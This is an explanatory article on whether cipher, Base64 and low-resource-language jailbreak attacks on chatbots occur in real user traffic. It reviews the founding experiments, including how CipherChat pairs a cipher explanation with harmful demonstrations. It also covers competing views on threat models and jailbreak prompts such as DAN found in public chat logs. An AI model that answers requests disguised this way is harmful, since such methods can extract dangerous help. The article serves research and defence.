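# Whether cipher, encoding and low-resource translation attacks occur in real user traffic

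## What cipher, encoding and translation attacks are

Cipher, encoding and translation attacks are attempts to get a harmful answer out of a language model by changing the form of a request while keeping its meaning. The attacker takes a request that the model would refuse in plain English and encodes it in Base64 (a standard code for turning data into printable characters), scrambles its letters by some rule, or translates it into a language such as Zulu. Researchers have tested models this way since 2023. Their experiments measured how often the attacks work, and finding out how often people try them on a working service requires different evidence.

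### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict text across an enormous corpus, and the model acquires its languages, facts and skills. Instruction training and safety training come next. People or another model rate candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. If the request is for help with a burglary, the preferred answer is a refusal. No developer can show the model every harmful request in every wording, so the model has to generalise from examples, most of which are ordinary sentences in widely spoken languages, especially English.

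A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its safety training would normally make it refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines success precisely enough to score. The attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P, and fails if the model refuses. Any other reply, such as a muddled one from a model that could not read P′, counts as unclear. The attacker can only use the chat interface, and cannot see the model's internals or change the operator's standing instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer under a stated test of this kind.

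### Three ways to rewrite a sentence

A harmless greeting shows what each method does to a text.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Hello, my friend |
| Base64 | SGVsbG8sIG15IGZyaWVuZA== |
| Letter shift of three places | Khoor, pb iulhqg |
| Zulu | Sawubona, mngani wami |

An encoding is a public, fixed way of rewriting text in other symbols, which anyone can reverse. Morse code and Base64 are both encodings. Base64 takes the bits that represent the text in groups of 24, enough for three English letters, and writes each group as four printable characters. Software uses it constantly, for instance to carry email attachments, so a Base64 string in a chat is not a sign of bad intent.

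A cipher scrambles text by a rule that the reader must already know or be told. The shift in the table, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, is the Caesar cipher, one of the oldest and weakest. Other ciphers swap whole words according to a private list. An attacker can also invent a rule for a single conversation and explain it to the model.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses an existing classification of languages by available data, under which about 94% of languages are low-resource, with some 1.2 billion speakers. Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani are low-resource, Bengali and Thai are mid-resource, and Hindi is high-resource. Unlike a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, a low-resource language can be a user's first language, as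 Zulu is for millions of people, and this matters for any study of real traffic.

Ciphers, encodings and translations, when used to disguise a request, are forms of obfuscation, as are misspellings and split words. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) groups ciphers and low-resource languages under prompt rewriting because both exploit kinds of input that are scarce in the training data.

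### The proposed cause

A model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request in Base64. Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation that most later work has repeated. Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a large model learns Base64 well enough to follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains no Base64 requests, so the model has never had an example of refusing one. Wei and colleagues used the term mismatched generalisation for this case, where the model's ability to follow instructions extends to Base64 but its refusals do not.

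Wei and colleagues also describe a second cause, competing objectives. Here the request can stay in plain English, which safety training covers well, but the attacker adds an instruction that conflicts with refusing. One such attack tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Models are trained to obey harmless-looking instructions like that, and in the text they learned from, a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes, so the model becomes more likely to comply. Role-play jailbreaks work largely in this way. More varied safety examples might close a gap in coverage, but they would not fix competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues traced to what the training optimises for.

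Mismatched generalisation predicts that a more capable model may be open to attacks that a weaker one cannot parse, because a model can only be attacked in a form it can read. Wei and colleagues saw this in ROT13, which shifts each letter by thirteen places. GPT-4's replies to ROT13 prompts were unclear 62% of the time, and Wei and colleagues guessed that a successor might read the cipher reliably. The direction of that guess has held up. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode complex ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. The prediction also led Wei and colleagues to argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 will pass a harmful request written in it.

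The explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm it only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their safety-training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood and the two causes as a prominent hypothesis. More recent evidence is broadly consistent with it. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation across many safety tests, likens current safety training to overfitting, in which a system learns its training cases too closely, because refusals rise on familiar risks but carry over poorly to others. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the same hypothesis using compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

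### The founding experiments

Three papers from the second half of 2023 established these attacks as a research subject. Every model they tested is now obsolete, but their numbers still come up in later arguments.

Wei and colleagues took the 16 harmful prompts that OpenAI had used to illustrate GPT-4's safety work and adapted 16 more from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which invited testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They ran 30 methods on each prompt, including an unmodified control, and labelled the replies by hand. When the prompts were unmodified, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude v1.3 gave none. When the prompts were encoded in Base64 and the models were asked to reply in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 prompts (34%) and Claude to 12 (38%). Under the same attack, GPT-3.5, the weaker model, gave a harmful answer 3% of the time and an unclear one 91%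 of the time, as one would expect if it could not read the input.

Those samples are small, and the attack depends on more than encoding the request. When only the request was in Base64 and the reply was in ordinary text, the success rate on GPT-4 fell to 9%. Wei and colleagues inferred that the opening words of a reply in ordinary text help steer the model towards refusing. The cheerful-phrase attack exploits the same property. The strongest attacks in the study combined Base64 with instructions like those in the cheerful-phrase attack, and the best of them succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4.

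A month later, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, presented CipherChat, a framework for holding a whole conversation in disguised text. They tested 199 prompts from each of 11 areas of harm in a Chinese safety benchmark, in Chinese and in English translation. With each prompt, the model received an instruction to act as an expert in the cipher, an explanation of the cipher, and three enciphered sample exchanges in which the assistant behaved badly. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were unsafe, and human checks in one area, crime, found its judgments right about 96% of the time. The most effective method in English replaced letters with their numeric ASCII codes. (Yuan and colleagues call this a cipher, but it is properly an encoding, because anyone can look the codes up.) Averaged over the 11 areas, it drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 72.1% of the time and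 from GPT-3.5 23.7% of the time. On the crime prompts, the Caesar cipher drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 73.4% of the time, while GPT-3.5 could not hold a conversation in it.

To test how much the encoding itself contributed, Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples in their prompt with harmless ones. GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses to the crime prompts fell from 68.3% to 2.0% for ASCII, but only from 73.4% to 25.6% for Caesar and from 55.3% to 39.7% for Morse. This suggests that the encoding mattered for Caesar and Morse but contributed almost nothing for ASCII. In a version named SelfCipher, they told the model that it was conversing in a secret code but used ordinary English throughout, and the rate was 70.9%. Yuan and colleagues read this as a hint that models have ciphers of their own. A simpler explanation is that the result came mostly from combining role-play with harmful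 examples. That would put SelfCipher nearer to competing objectives, since safety training certainly covered plain English.

Two further results show the attack's limits at the time. Letter ciphers that Yuan and colleagues invented, which could not have appeared in pretraining data, failed even with more than ten examples. Claude 2 could converse in ASCII and gave valid replies to the crime prompts 96% of the time, but none of those replies was unsafe. A model's ability to read encoded text therefore did not guarantee that its refusals would fail.

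Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 without elaborate prompts or any other added text, then translated the answers back into English. Human annotators then classified the answers.

| Form of the 520 requests | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
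| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Base64 | 0.19% | 99.62% | 0.19% |

The figure people remember from this paper, 79% (79.04% before rounding), is a combined score. It counts a request as successful if GPT-4 answered it in any one of the four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues meant it to represent an attacker who tries several languages and keeps whatever works. Their abstract and the 2024 survey both give the number without that rule, so it is easy to mistake for the success rate of a single translation. The fair comparison is with other groups of four languages under the same rule, and the low-resource score is still far higher than the mid-resource (21.92%) and high-resource (10.96%) scores.

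The Base64 attack in the table worked on a third of Wei and colleagues' prompts but on only one of Yong and colleagues' 520 requests. The two studies used different prompts and different versions of GPT-4, and Yong and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have added protection against Base64 in the meantime. If so, the protection was narrow, because Yuan and colleagues' Caesar and Morse attacks worked on the same June 2023 version. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that later studies also found more unsafe answers in lower-resource languages. These results don't show how often the attacks work on current models, but a review by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded that refusing plain harmful requests more reliably does not make newer models robust to jailbreaks.

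### From test prompts to real traffic

In all three experiments, researchers chose the harmful requests and transformed them. Wei and colleagues took the four most popular attacks from a public website where people shared jailbreaks, but those were role-play prompts. The Zulu prompts came from a translation service rather than from real users, so their 53% success rate doesn't show how often people attempt such attacks.

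*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, where researchers modify existing images to test a system, from natural ones, where unmodified images come from a new source. For language models, a constructed shift is a difference from the training data that researchers create on purpose by transforming prompts, such as by putting an English request through Google Translate into Zulu. A naturally occurring shift arises because real users write differently, as when a Zulu speaker types a question in Zulu. Yong and colleagues recognized this limitation in their own design and called for tests on what speakers of these languages actually write. Deng and colleagues, working at about the same time, considered ordinary speakers as well as attackers.

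A criminal who types a Base64 request into a live chatbot fits neither definition well, because the disguise is deliberate but no researcher made it. How common such people are is a question of prevalence, which is the share of messages or conversations in a stated body of traffic that contain a given kind of attack. Measuring it requires deployment logs, which record what users of a working service typed and what the model answered.

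Anyone can search public chat datasets for encoded text or count the languages in them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have their chats collected in exchange for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size and contains conversations with 25 models from up to 210,000 internet addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how users' habits form. Both datasets include only what people typed into a free service that they knew was recording them.

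Companies' private logs cover far more people than public datasets do, but outsiders can rarely check what a company reports from them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) is typical. Its main data, conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, cannot be released, so the paper repeats its analysis on a larger edition of WildChat that other researchers can inspect.

Researchers occasionally obtain an attacker's own records. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who copied his AI agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the man's entire working directory and gave it to security researchers, who could then read every prompt he had typed, along with the models' replies and reasoning. Such records leave little doubt about intent, which chat datasets seldom reveal, but they are available only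 when an attacker makes a mistake.

The remaining source is reported incidents, the accounts of misuse that AI companies, security firms and journalists publish. These can establish that someone used a method at least once, but not how common it is, because they include only misuse that somebody noticed and don't give the total traffic to compare it with.

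## Three views of what these failures show

Even if a company published a count of every encoded request in its logs, people would disagree about what the number meant, because they care about these attacks for different reasons. The realism view is that tests should follow what users and attackers really do, so failures on rare constructed inputs should count for little. The adversary view is that rare inputs still matter, because a determined attacker picks whatever input works. People who hold the diagnostic view care less about who uses the attack and treat a failure as evidence of how far safety training generalises.

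The dispute predates chatbots and goes back to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. In the classic case, a researcher alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against such changes, and some of them had begun to ask who the attacker was supposed to be. They did not divide neatly into camps, and Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, co-wrote both the 2018 paper that set out the realism view and the 2019 paper that set out the adversary view.

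### The realism view

The argument is that attackers want a result, such as a stolen password, and don't particularly care about fooling a classifier, so they take the easiest route to that result. Defenders have limited time, and many defences make a system slightly worse for ordinary users. Defenders should therefore work on the routes that attackers take, or have good reason to take soon.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, illustrated this argument with the example of a stop sign. Papers on adversarial examples often warned that an attacker could make self-driving cars crash by subtly altering a stop sign. Altering the sign this way takes expertise and may not fool the system in an actual car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs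 also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to handle missing signs even when there is no attacker.

Other popular examples had the same weakness. A driver who wants to avoid being identified by a traffic camera can spray the number plate so that it glares in the photograph. Making the software misread the plate only guarantees that a person will look at the picture. More than fifty defence papers assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers needed their changes to be undetectable, but could not find a compelling example.

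Many of the defences also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures, so an attacker who submitted ordinary pictures and waited for a mistake would succeed more often against the defended system than against the original. For language models, the equivalent drawback is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. Mia and colleagues found that jailbreak defences can cause substantial over-refusal and also slow the model's replies.

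Gilmer and colleagues did praise one defence against disguised text, because it addressed a trick that email spammers were using widely at the time. Spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a filter that could handle the misspellings. On the realism view, tests on disguised text are therefore justified if there is evidence that somebody is sending it.

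Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly from examples, while *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of real attacks. A gradient, in this sense, is calculated from a model's internals and shows which small changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a mistake. The strongest attacks on image classifiers rely on gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not classify about 9,000 pages with confidence, and experts had to decide. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the system's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the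 researchers found tricks that have been around for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. The researchers concluded that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the attacker's time.

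Applied to language models, the argument is that blocking ciphers prevents little harm while easier methods still work. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask for it plainly, invent a respectable reason for asking, or paste in a role-play prompt from a website. A cipher usually takes more work than any of these, and the answer may come back garbled.

The amount of research on obfuscation is not evidence that people use it. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used 932 security papers to list 507 types of attack and method, 106 of which appeared in none of the papers. Obfuscation was the largest group of techniques, with 132 types, ahead of persuasion with 122. The group includes disguised wording, but also the strings of nonsense characters that some automated attacks add to a request. The list counts what researchers have thought of. Iyer and colleagues say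 that research attention doesn't match real threats, although the neglected threat they have in mind is the sabotage of services.

The realism argument is weakest where it infers that nobody uses these attacks because nobody has seen them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients after all, and that they have no proof either way. Their phishing data contained only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Attackers also might not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes, without testing it, that they might find similar flaws by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. Random search would presumably take longer, but an absence of gradient-based attacks wouldn't show that the flaws are out of reach.

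Some of the realism argument also depends on conditions that don't hold for chatbots. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies that argument to systems that detect network intrusions, because an outsider cannot see such a model's gradients or easily query it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compared the six most studied attacks with the way 271 practitioners use AI. Iyer and colleagues report that the study found researchers often assume more access than a real attacker would have. But anyone can query a chatbot and see its reply at once, and cipher and translation attacks need only the chat window.

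Some of these attacks take little effort. The CipherChat prompts took some work to build, but Yong and colleagues needed only Google Translate. The argument that the attacks take too much effort is therefore much stronger for elaborate ciphers than for translation. A defender of the realism view can reply that if translation is easy and effective, and has been public since 2023, attackers have had every reason to use it, so a failure to find them using it would be informative. That reply works only if the attacks would show up in the logs being searched.

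### The adversary view

Averages over all users mainly reflect typical users, who are not looking for help with a nerve agent. If one user in ten million is, the prevalence of each jailbreak across the whole service is almost no help in predicting what that person will try. He can keep trying until something works, so a defence that stops the hundred most common jailbreaks still fails if he finds another that works.

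In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. An evaluator who runs a few standard attacks learns little when they fail, since other researchers tuned those attacks against other defences. The evaluator has to ask what would defeat this particular defence and then try it. Carlini and colleagues recommend imagining an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack.

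They also assume that the adversary knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883. A designer may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Everything else must be safe to publish. A model that is secure only if nobody thinks to ask in Zulu breaks this rule, because the defender has no key to change and the method is already published.

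Publication also matters because one skilled person may spend weeks finding a cipher that works, and everyone else can then copy it. This differs from the stop sign comparison, because knocking over one sign affects one junction, while a working prompt can be reused wherever the same model is available. Goodfellow made a related point in a dissenting subsection of the Gilmer paper. He wrote that an error's importance for security depends partly on whether it is easy to find, whether many models share it and whether an attacker can repeat it. An error can have all of these properties and still occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs.

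The obvious objection to testing against an infinitely thorough adversary is that such an adversary always wins. Apruzzese and colleagues say that any attack will succeed given enough resources, and that a defence can only increase the resources required. If every system fails the test, a company can't use it to decide what to repair first. The adversary may also not resemble any real attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that the much-discussed attacker of self-driving cars may have little financial motive to harm them. They also concede that where an attack is very unlikely and a mistake under attack would do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

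That concession leaves the adversary view intact for attacks whose success would be very costly, and this is how AI companies apply it. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. The stated worry is that many more people would become capable of that sort of damage. (The policy has changed several times since. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.)

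Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to models over the threshold. In its report on how it deploys them, the company says it is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed, accurate answers to most of the questions in a field despite the safeguards. A cipher is a natural candidate because a rule that rewrites one question will rewrite them all, but the answers also have to be accurate and detailed. Anthropic's response includes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and stronger ones that search past traffic for attempted jailbreaks.

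Anthropic's February 2026 risk report reflects the same reasoning. When Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology, it uses a variant trained to refuse less often. The test is meant to measure the worst that could happen if someone stole the model or had a highly effective jailbreak, but not how likely an attacker is to succeed.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says the measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, harms unrelated to these weapons, or requests for single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. For example, a cipher used only to get a rude joke is outside their scope. Anthropic therefore assumes a thorough adversary only for a small set of catastrophic harms, which it chose by ranking threats, much as the realists recommend.

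There is some evidence that people with such aims exist. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. The possible damage has also grown. According to the news outlet WDBO, the report says that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence is no longer certain for today's models. None of this shows that the people concerned used ciphers, which can only be checked by looking at what known attackers typed.

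### The diagnostic view

A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Zulu has evidently processed the Zulu well enough to answer. Since the request means the same thing in both languages, the English refusal must have depended partly on the wording or the language. The model may therefore also fail to refuse requests in other unfamiliar forms that no attacker designed and no tester has tried, such as a regional dialect or a file full of technical shorthand. This could be true even if nobody ever sent a Zulu jailbreak to a working service.

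Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation is the usual form of this argument for language models, but researchers had similar reasons for studying image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to test a system against an adversary. One is that somebody might attack it. Another is that attacks reveal rare failures that ordinary testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, and will almost certainly conclude that the system is sound. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly. If a capable adversary searches and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that chance will not produce a failure either. The third reason is that these failures expose a gap between machines and people, since an image classifier that outperforms humans on ordinary pictures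 can do no better than guessing on altered ones.

Nicholas Carlini put the research motive more bluntly in *Attacks That Matter* (2021), the slides for a talk. He urged his colleagues to attack and defend real systems, and also wrote that he did not care whether a defence was robust so long as "we learn something new". Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar position. They suggested presenting much of the work on small alterations as a contribution to machine learning in general, and they thought the errors it finds were worth removing where possible, whether or not there is an attacker.

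The history of that work is also the best argument against the diagnostic view. Goodfellow and his co-authors had proposed small pixel changes as an easily measured toy problem, hoping that whatever solved it would solve harder problems too. Gilmer and colleagues reported that by 2018 the best solutions trained the model directly on the measure and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. When they changed only the unimportant background pixels in images of handwritten digits, a leading defence failed every time. Similarly, a developer could stop a language model's Base64 failures by adding Base64 requests to its safety training, but the model might refuse other harmful requests no more reliably than before. In that case, the failures might have reflected only a weakness specific to Base64.

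Carlini and colleagues argued that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, but they thought it almost certain that a system that fails on small changes will also fail on realistic attacks. Applied to ciphers, this would mean that failing a Base64 test is much more informative than passing one. But they asserted their claim without measuring it, and they were writing about attackers. Their claim leaves open whether a model that fails on Base64 also fails on an ordinary user's messages with unusual spelling.

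Gilmer and colleagues offered a more practical answer, which is to test on held-out transformations. The developer trains the model on some families of disguise and tests it on others. Unlike a single attack success rate, this shows whether training fixed only particular weaknesses or taught the model something more general about what to refuse. In the second case, refusals also improve on the disguises kept out of training.

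A second explanation to rule out is that a model may read Zulu well enough to recognise a request for instructions but too poorly to notice that the instructions are for something harmful. Failures caused by poor comprehension should become less common as models get better at Zulu. But if refusals depend on wording, better Zulu might make the problem worse by making the answers more useful.

### Expected harm

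Much of the disagreement between the realism and adversary views comes down to the size of four numbers. The harm to expect from one kind of attack over some period is

expected harm = messages × prevalence × success rate × severity

Here "messages" means the total number of messages the service receives, and severity is the average harm per harmful answer. Messages times prevalence gives the number of attempts, and attempts times the success rate gives the number of harmful answers.

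The figures in this example are invented. A service receives a billion messages. Some contain role-play jailbreaks, and far fewer contain ciphers. Severity is in arbitrary units, with the average harmful answer to a role-play prompt set at 1.

| | Role-play | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100 |
| Success rate | 1% | 20% |
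| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 20 |
| Severity of each answer | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 20,000 |

In this example, ciphers are a thousand times rarer than role-play but do twenty times as much harm. This result depends heavily on the severity figure. Role-play produces fifty times as many harmful answers, so the two attacks do equal harm when the average answer to a cipher prompt is fifty times as bad. Below 50, role-play does more harm. At a severity of 10, ciphers contribute 200 units of harm and role-play contributes 1,000.

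Any difference in severity has to come from the people who use ciphers, because a recipe for a poison is no more dangerous in Base64 than in plain text. If they mostly want terrible things, a severity of 1,000 may be reasonable. If they are mostly hobbyists who enjoy the puzzle or researchers running tests, severity may be lower than for role-play. The formula therefore narrows the dispute over whether ciphers matter to the question of who uses them.

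A serious threat could also go unseen. If one message in 10 million is a cipher attack, a random sample of a million messages has only about a 10% chance of containing any, so even an accurate review of the sample would probably find none.

Goodfellow had used a simpler version of this reasoning in his part of the Gilmer paper. He thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either never or always present, so he asked how often one would have to be present for a defence to be worthwhile. In a comparison from his earlier work with Kannan and Kurakin, one image defence became worthwhile once an attacker was present 7.1% of the time. At that point there are about 13 ordinary inputs for every attack, so the defence must have gained about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it lost on ordinary inputs. The comparison treats all errors as equally bad. If an error under attack were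 a thousand times as bad as an ordinary one, the same defence would be worthwhile with about one attack in 13,000 inputs.

The formula has limits that matter for both sides. Its terms can affect one another, most clearly when prevalence changes. If someone published a convenient version of the cipher and it became as common as role-play, expected harm in the example would rise a thousandfold, to 20 million, assuming the new users had the same aims as the original ones. They probably would not, and average severity would then fall. Repeated attempts cause another problem. Five independent tries at 20% each give one person about a 67% chance of at least one harmful answer, but a second copy of the same answer adds little harm.

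Expected harm also differs from the harm a defence would prevent. Blocking ciphers prevents the full 20,000 units of harm only if the people who used them give up. Some would move to role-play or to another company's model, so the block would prevent less. This is the realists' point about the easiest route. It also applies to blocking role-play, since some people who lose that method may take up ciphers, and the cipher figures from before the change would then be too low.

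The diagnostic view relates to the formula differently because it concerns rows that are missing from the table, such as disguises nobody has invented yet, or harmful requests that ordinary users make in an unusual dialect. No logs or experiments supply a success rate for those rows, but on this view the success rate of a known attack helps to estimate it.

### Where the views part

How common the attacks are matters most to the realism view. If a substantial share of real jailbreak attempts used ciphers or translation, realists would have to treat these attacks as they treated misspelled spam. Very low counts would support the realists, provided the counting method could have detected the attacks. Low counts would barely weaken the adversary view, because a rare attack can still account for most of the total harm if it is severe enough.

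It therefore matters who uses these attacks. Finding many ciphers in the records of serious attackers would strongly support the adversary view, even if the overall count were tiny. If those attackers instead asked in plain language or claimed to be security testers, the argument that attackers take the easiest route would seem right for the attackers who matter most. Contests and bug bounties provide weaker evidence because the organisers' rules and prizes influence which methods people choose.

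Both views also depend on which systems, if any, the attacks still work against. Companies now put safety classifiers around their models. A reply can also count as harmful under a researcher's test but be too vague or garbled to help anyone. If current systems stop nearly all of these attacks or give useless answers, the success rate in the formula falls towards zero and the severity figure hardly matters.

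The diagnostic view would gain support if models that fail more often on ciphers also failed more often on unusual messages from ordinary users, or on disguises their developers had never seen. Otherwise, researchers would learn little from a cipher failure except about ciphers, even if they could reproduce it reliably.

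## What public chat logs contain

Outsiders can start investigating how common these attacks are with two large public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. No known study has counted the Base64, cipher or translated attacks in either one. Researchers have examined jailbreaks in these logs in other ways, and the jailbreaks they describe are mostly in ordinary language.

### Two free chatbots and their users

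Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users needed no account but had to agree to the release of their chats. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from their own free website, where people could talk to one model or compare two. The site's best-known feature, Chatbot Arena, shows answers from two unnamed models and lets the user vote for the better answer.

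| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76% of conversations) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in 49% of conversations |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% | 3.08% (from a small sample) |

Neither group of users closely represents the customers of a commercial product. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. The two groups also asked for different kinds of help. Writing accounted for 62% of a sample of WildChat requests and coding for less than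 7%, whereas most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M were about coding and software.

Both logs probably overstate how common jailbreaks are in general. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreak prompts in such datasets, says that people attempt them more often on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones. The logs probably include too many hobbyists testing new models, who might try Base64 out of curiosity, and too few people planning serious crimes, who have good reason to avoid a service that says it will publish their messages.

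The rate of jailbreak attempts also varies widely between models within one log. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if the moderation tool flagged anything the user wrote. Attempts made up 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, 5.0% of those with GPT-4 and 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B. They also found clusters of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk. Because users didn't have to register, a few persistent people could make a method look popular.

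Users of most models in these logs had little reason to use a cipher. Vicuna-13B had no dedicated safety training. The moderation tool flagged a user's message in 15,925 of its conversations and a reply in 13,463, so people who asked it for something objectionable usually got it. GPT-3.5 did refuse, but Wei and colleagues found that it could rarely understand Base64. GPT-4 could, and it was available in WildChat, but Zhao and colleagues suspended their GPT-4 chatbot to save money from July to October 2023, when the founding papers on encodings, ciphers and translation appeared. LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023, before the translation paper came out. Even a perfect count of these attacks in the logs would mostly describe what people did before the attacks were well known, on models that didn't require them or couldn't read them.

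### Prompts that people copy

Zhao and colleagues noticed that many WildChat users had pasted in exact copies of jailbreak prompts that were circulating online, and they counted the seven most prominent. Together these appear 9,845 times, which is about 0.4% of the log's 2.6 million turns if each appearance is a separate turn. The most frequent, Narotica, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. Do Anything Now (DAN), which tells the model to play a character free of the usual rules, appears less often (2,337 times) but came from more users (531).

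Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either of two toxicity classifiers flagged the reply. DAN succeeded 16% of the time and Narotica 62%. Several other jailbreaks have names that suggest a sexual purpose, such as NsfwGPT and EroticaChan. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's tool flagged, and for 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. People who want an erotic story want to read it comfortably in a language they know, so a method that returns Base64 or Zulu suits them poorly. Their habits are therefore weak evidence of what someone seeking a short set of dangerous instructions would do.

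For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, according to the platforms' own labels and the researchers' checks. The researchers grouped the jailbreak prompts by similarity of wording into 131 families and looked closely at the 11 largest.

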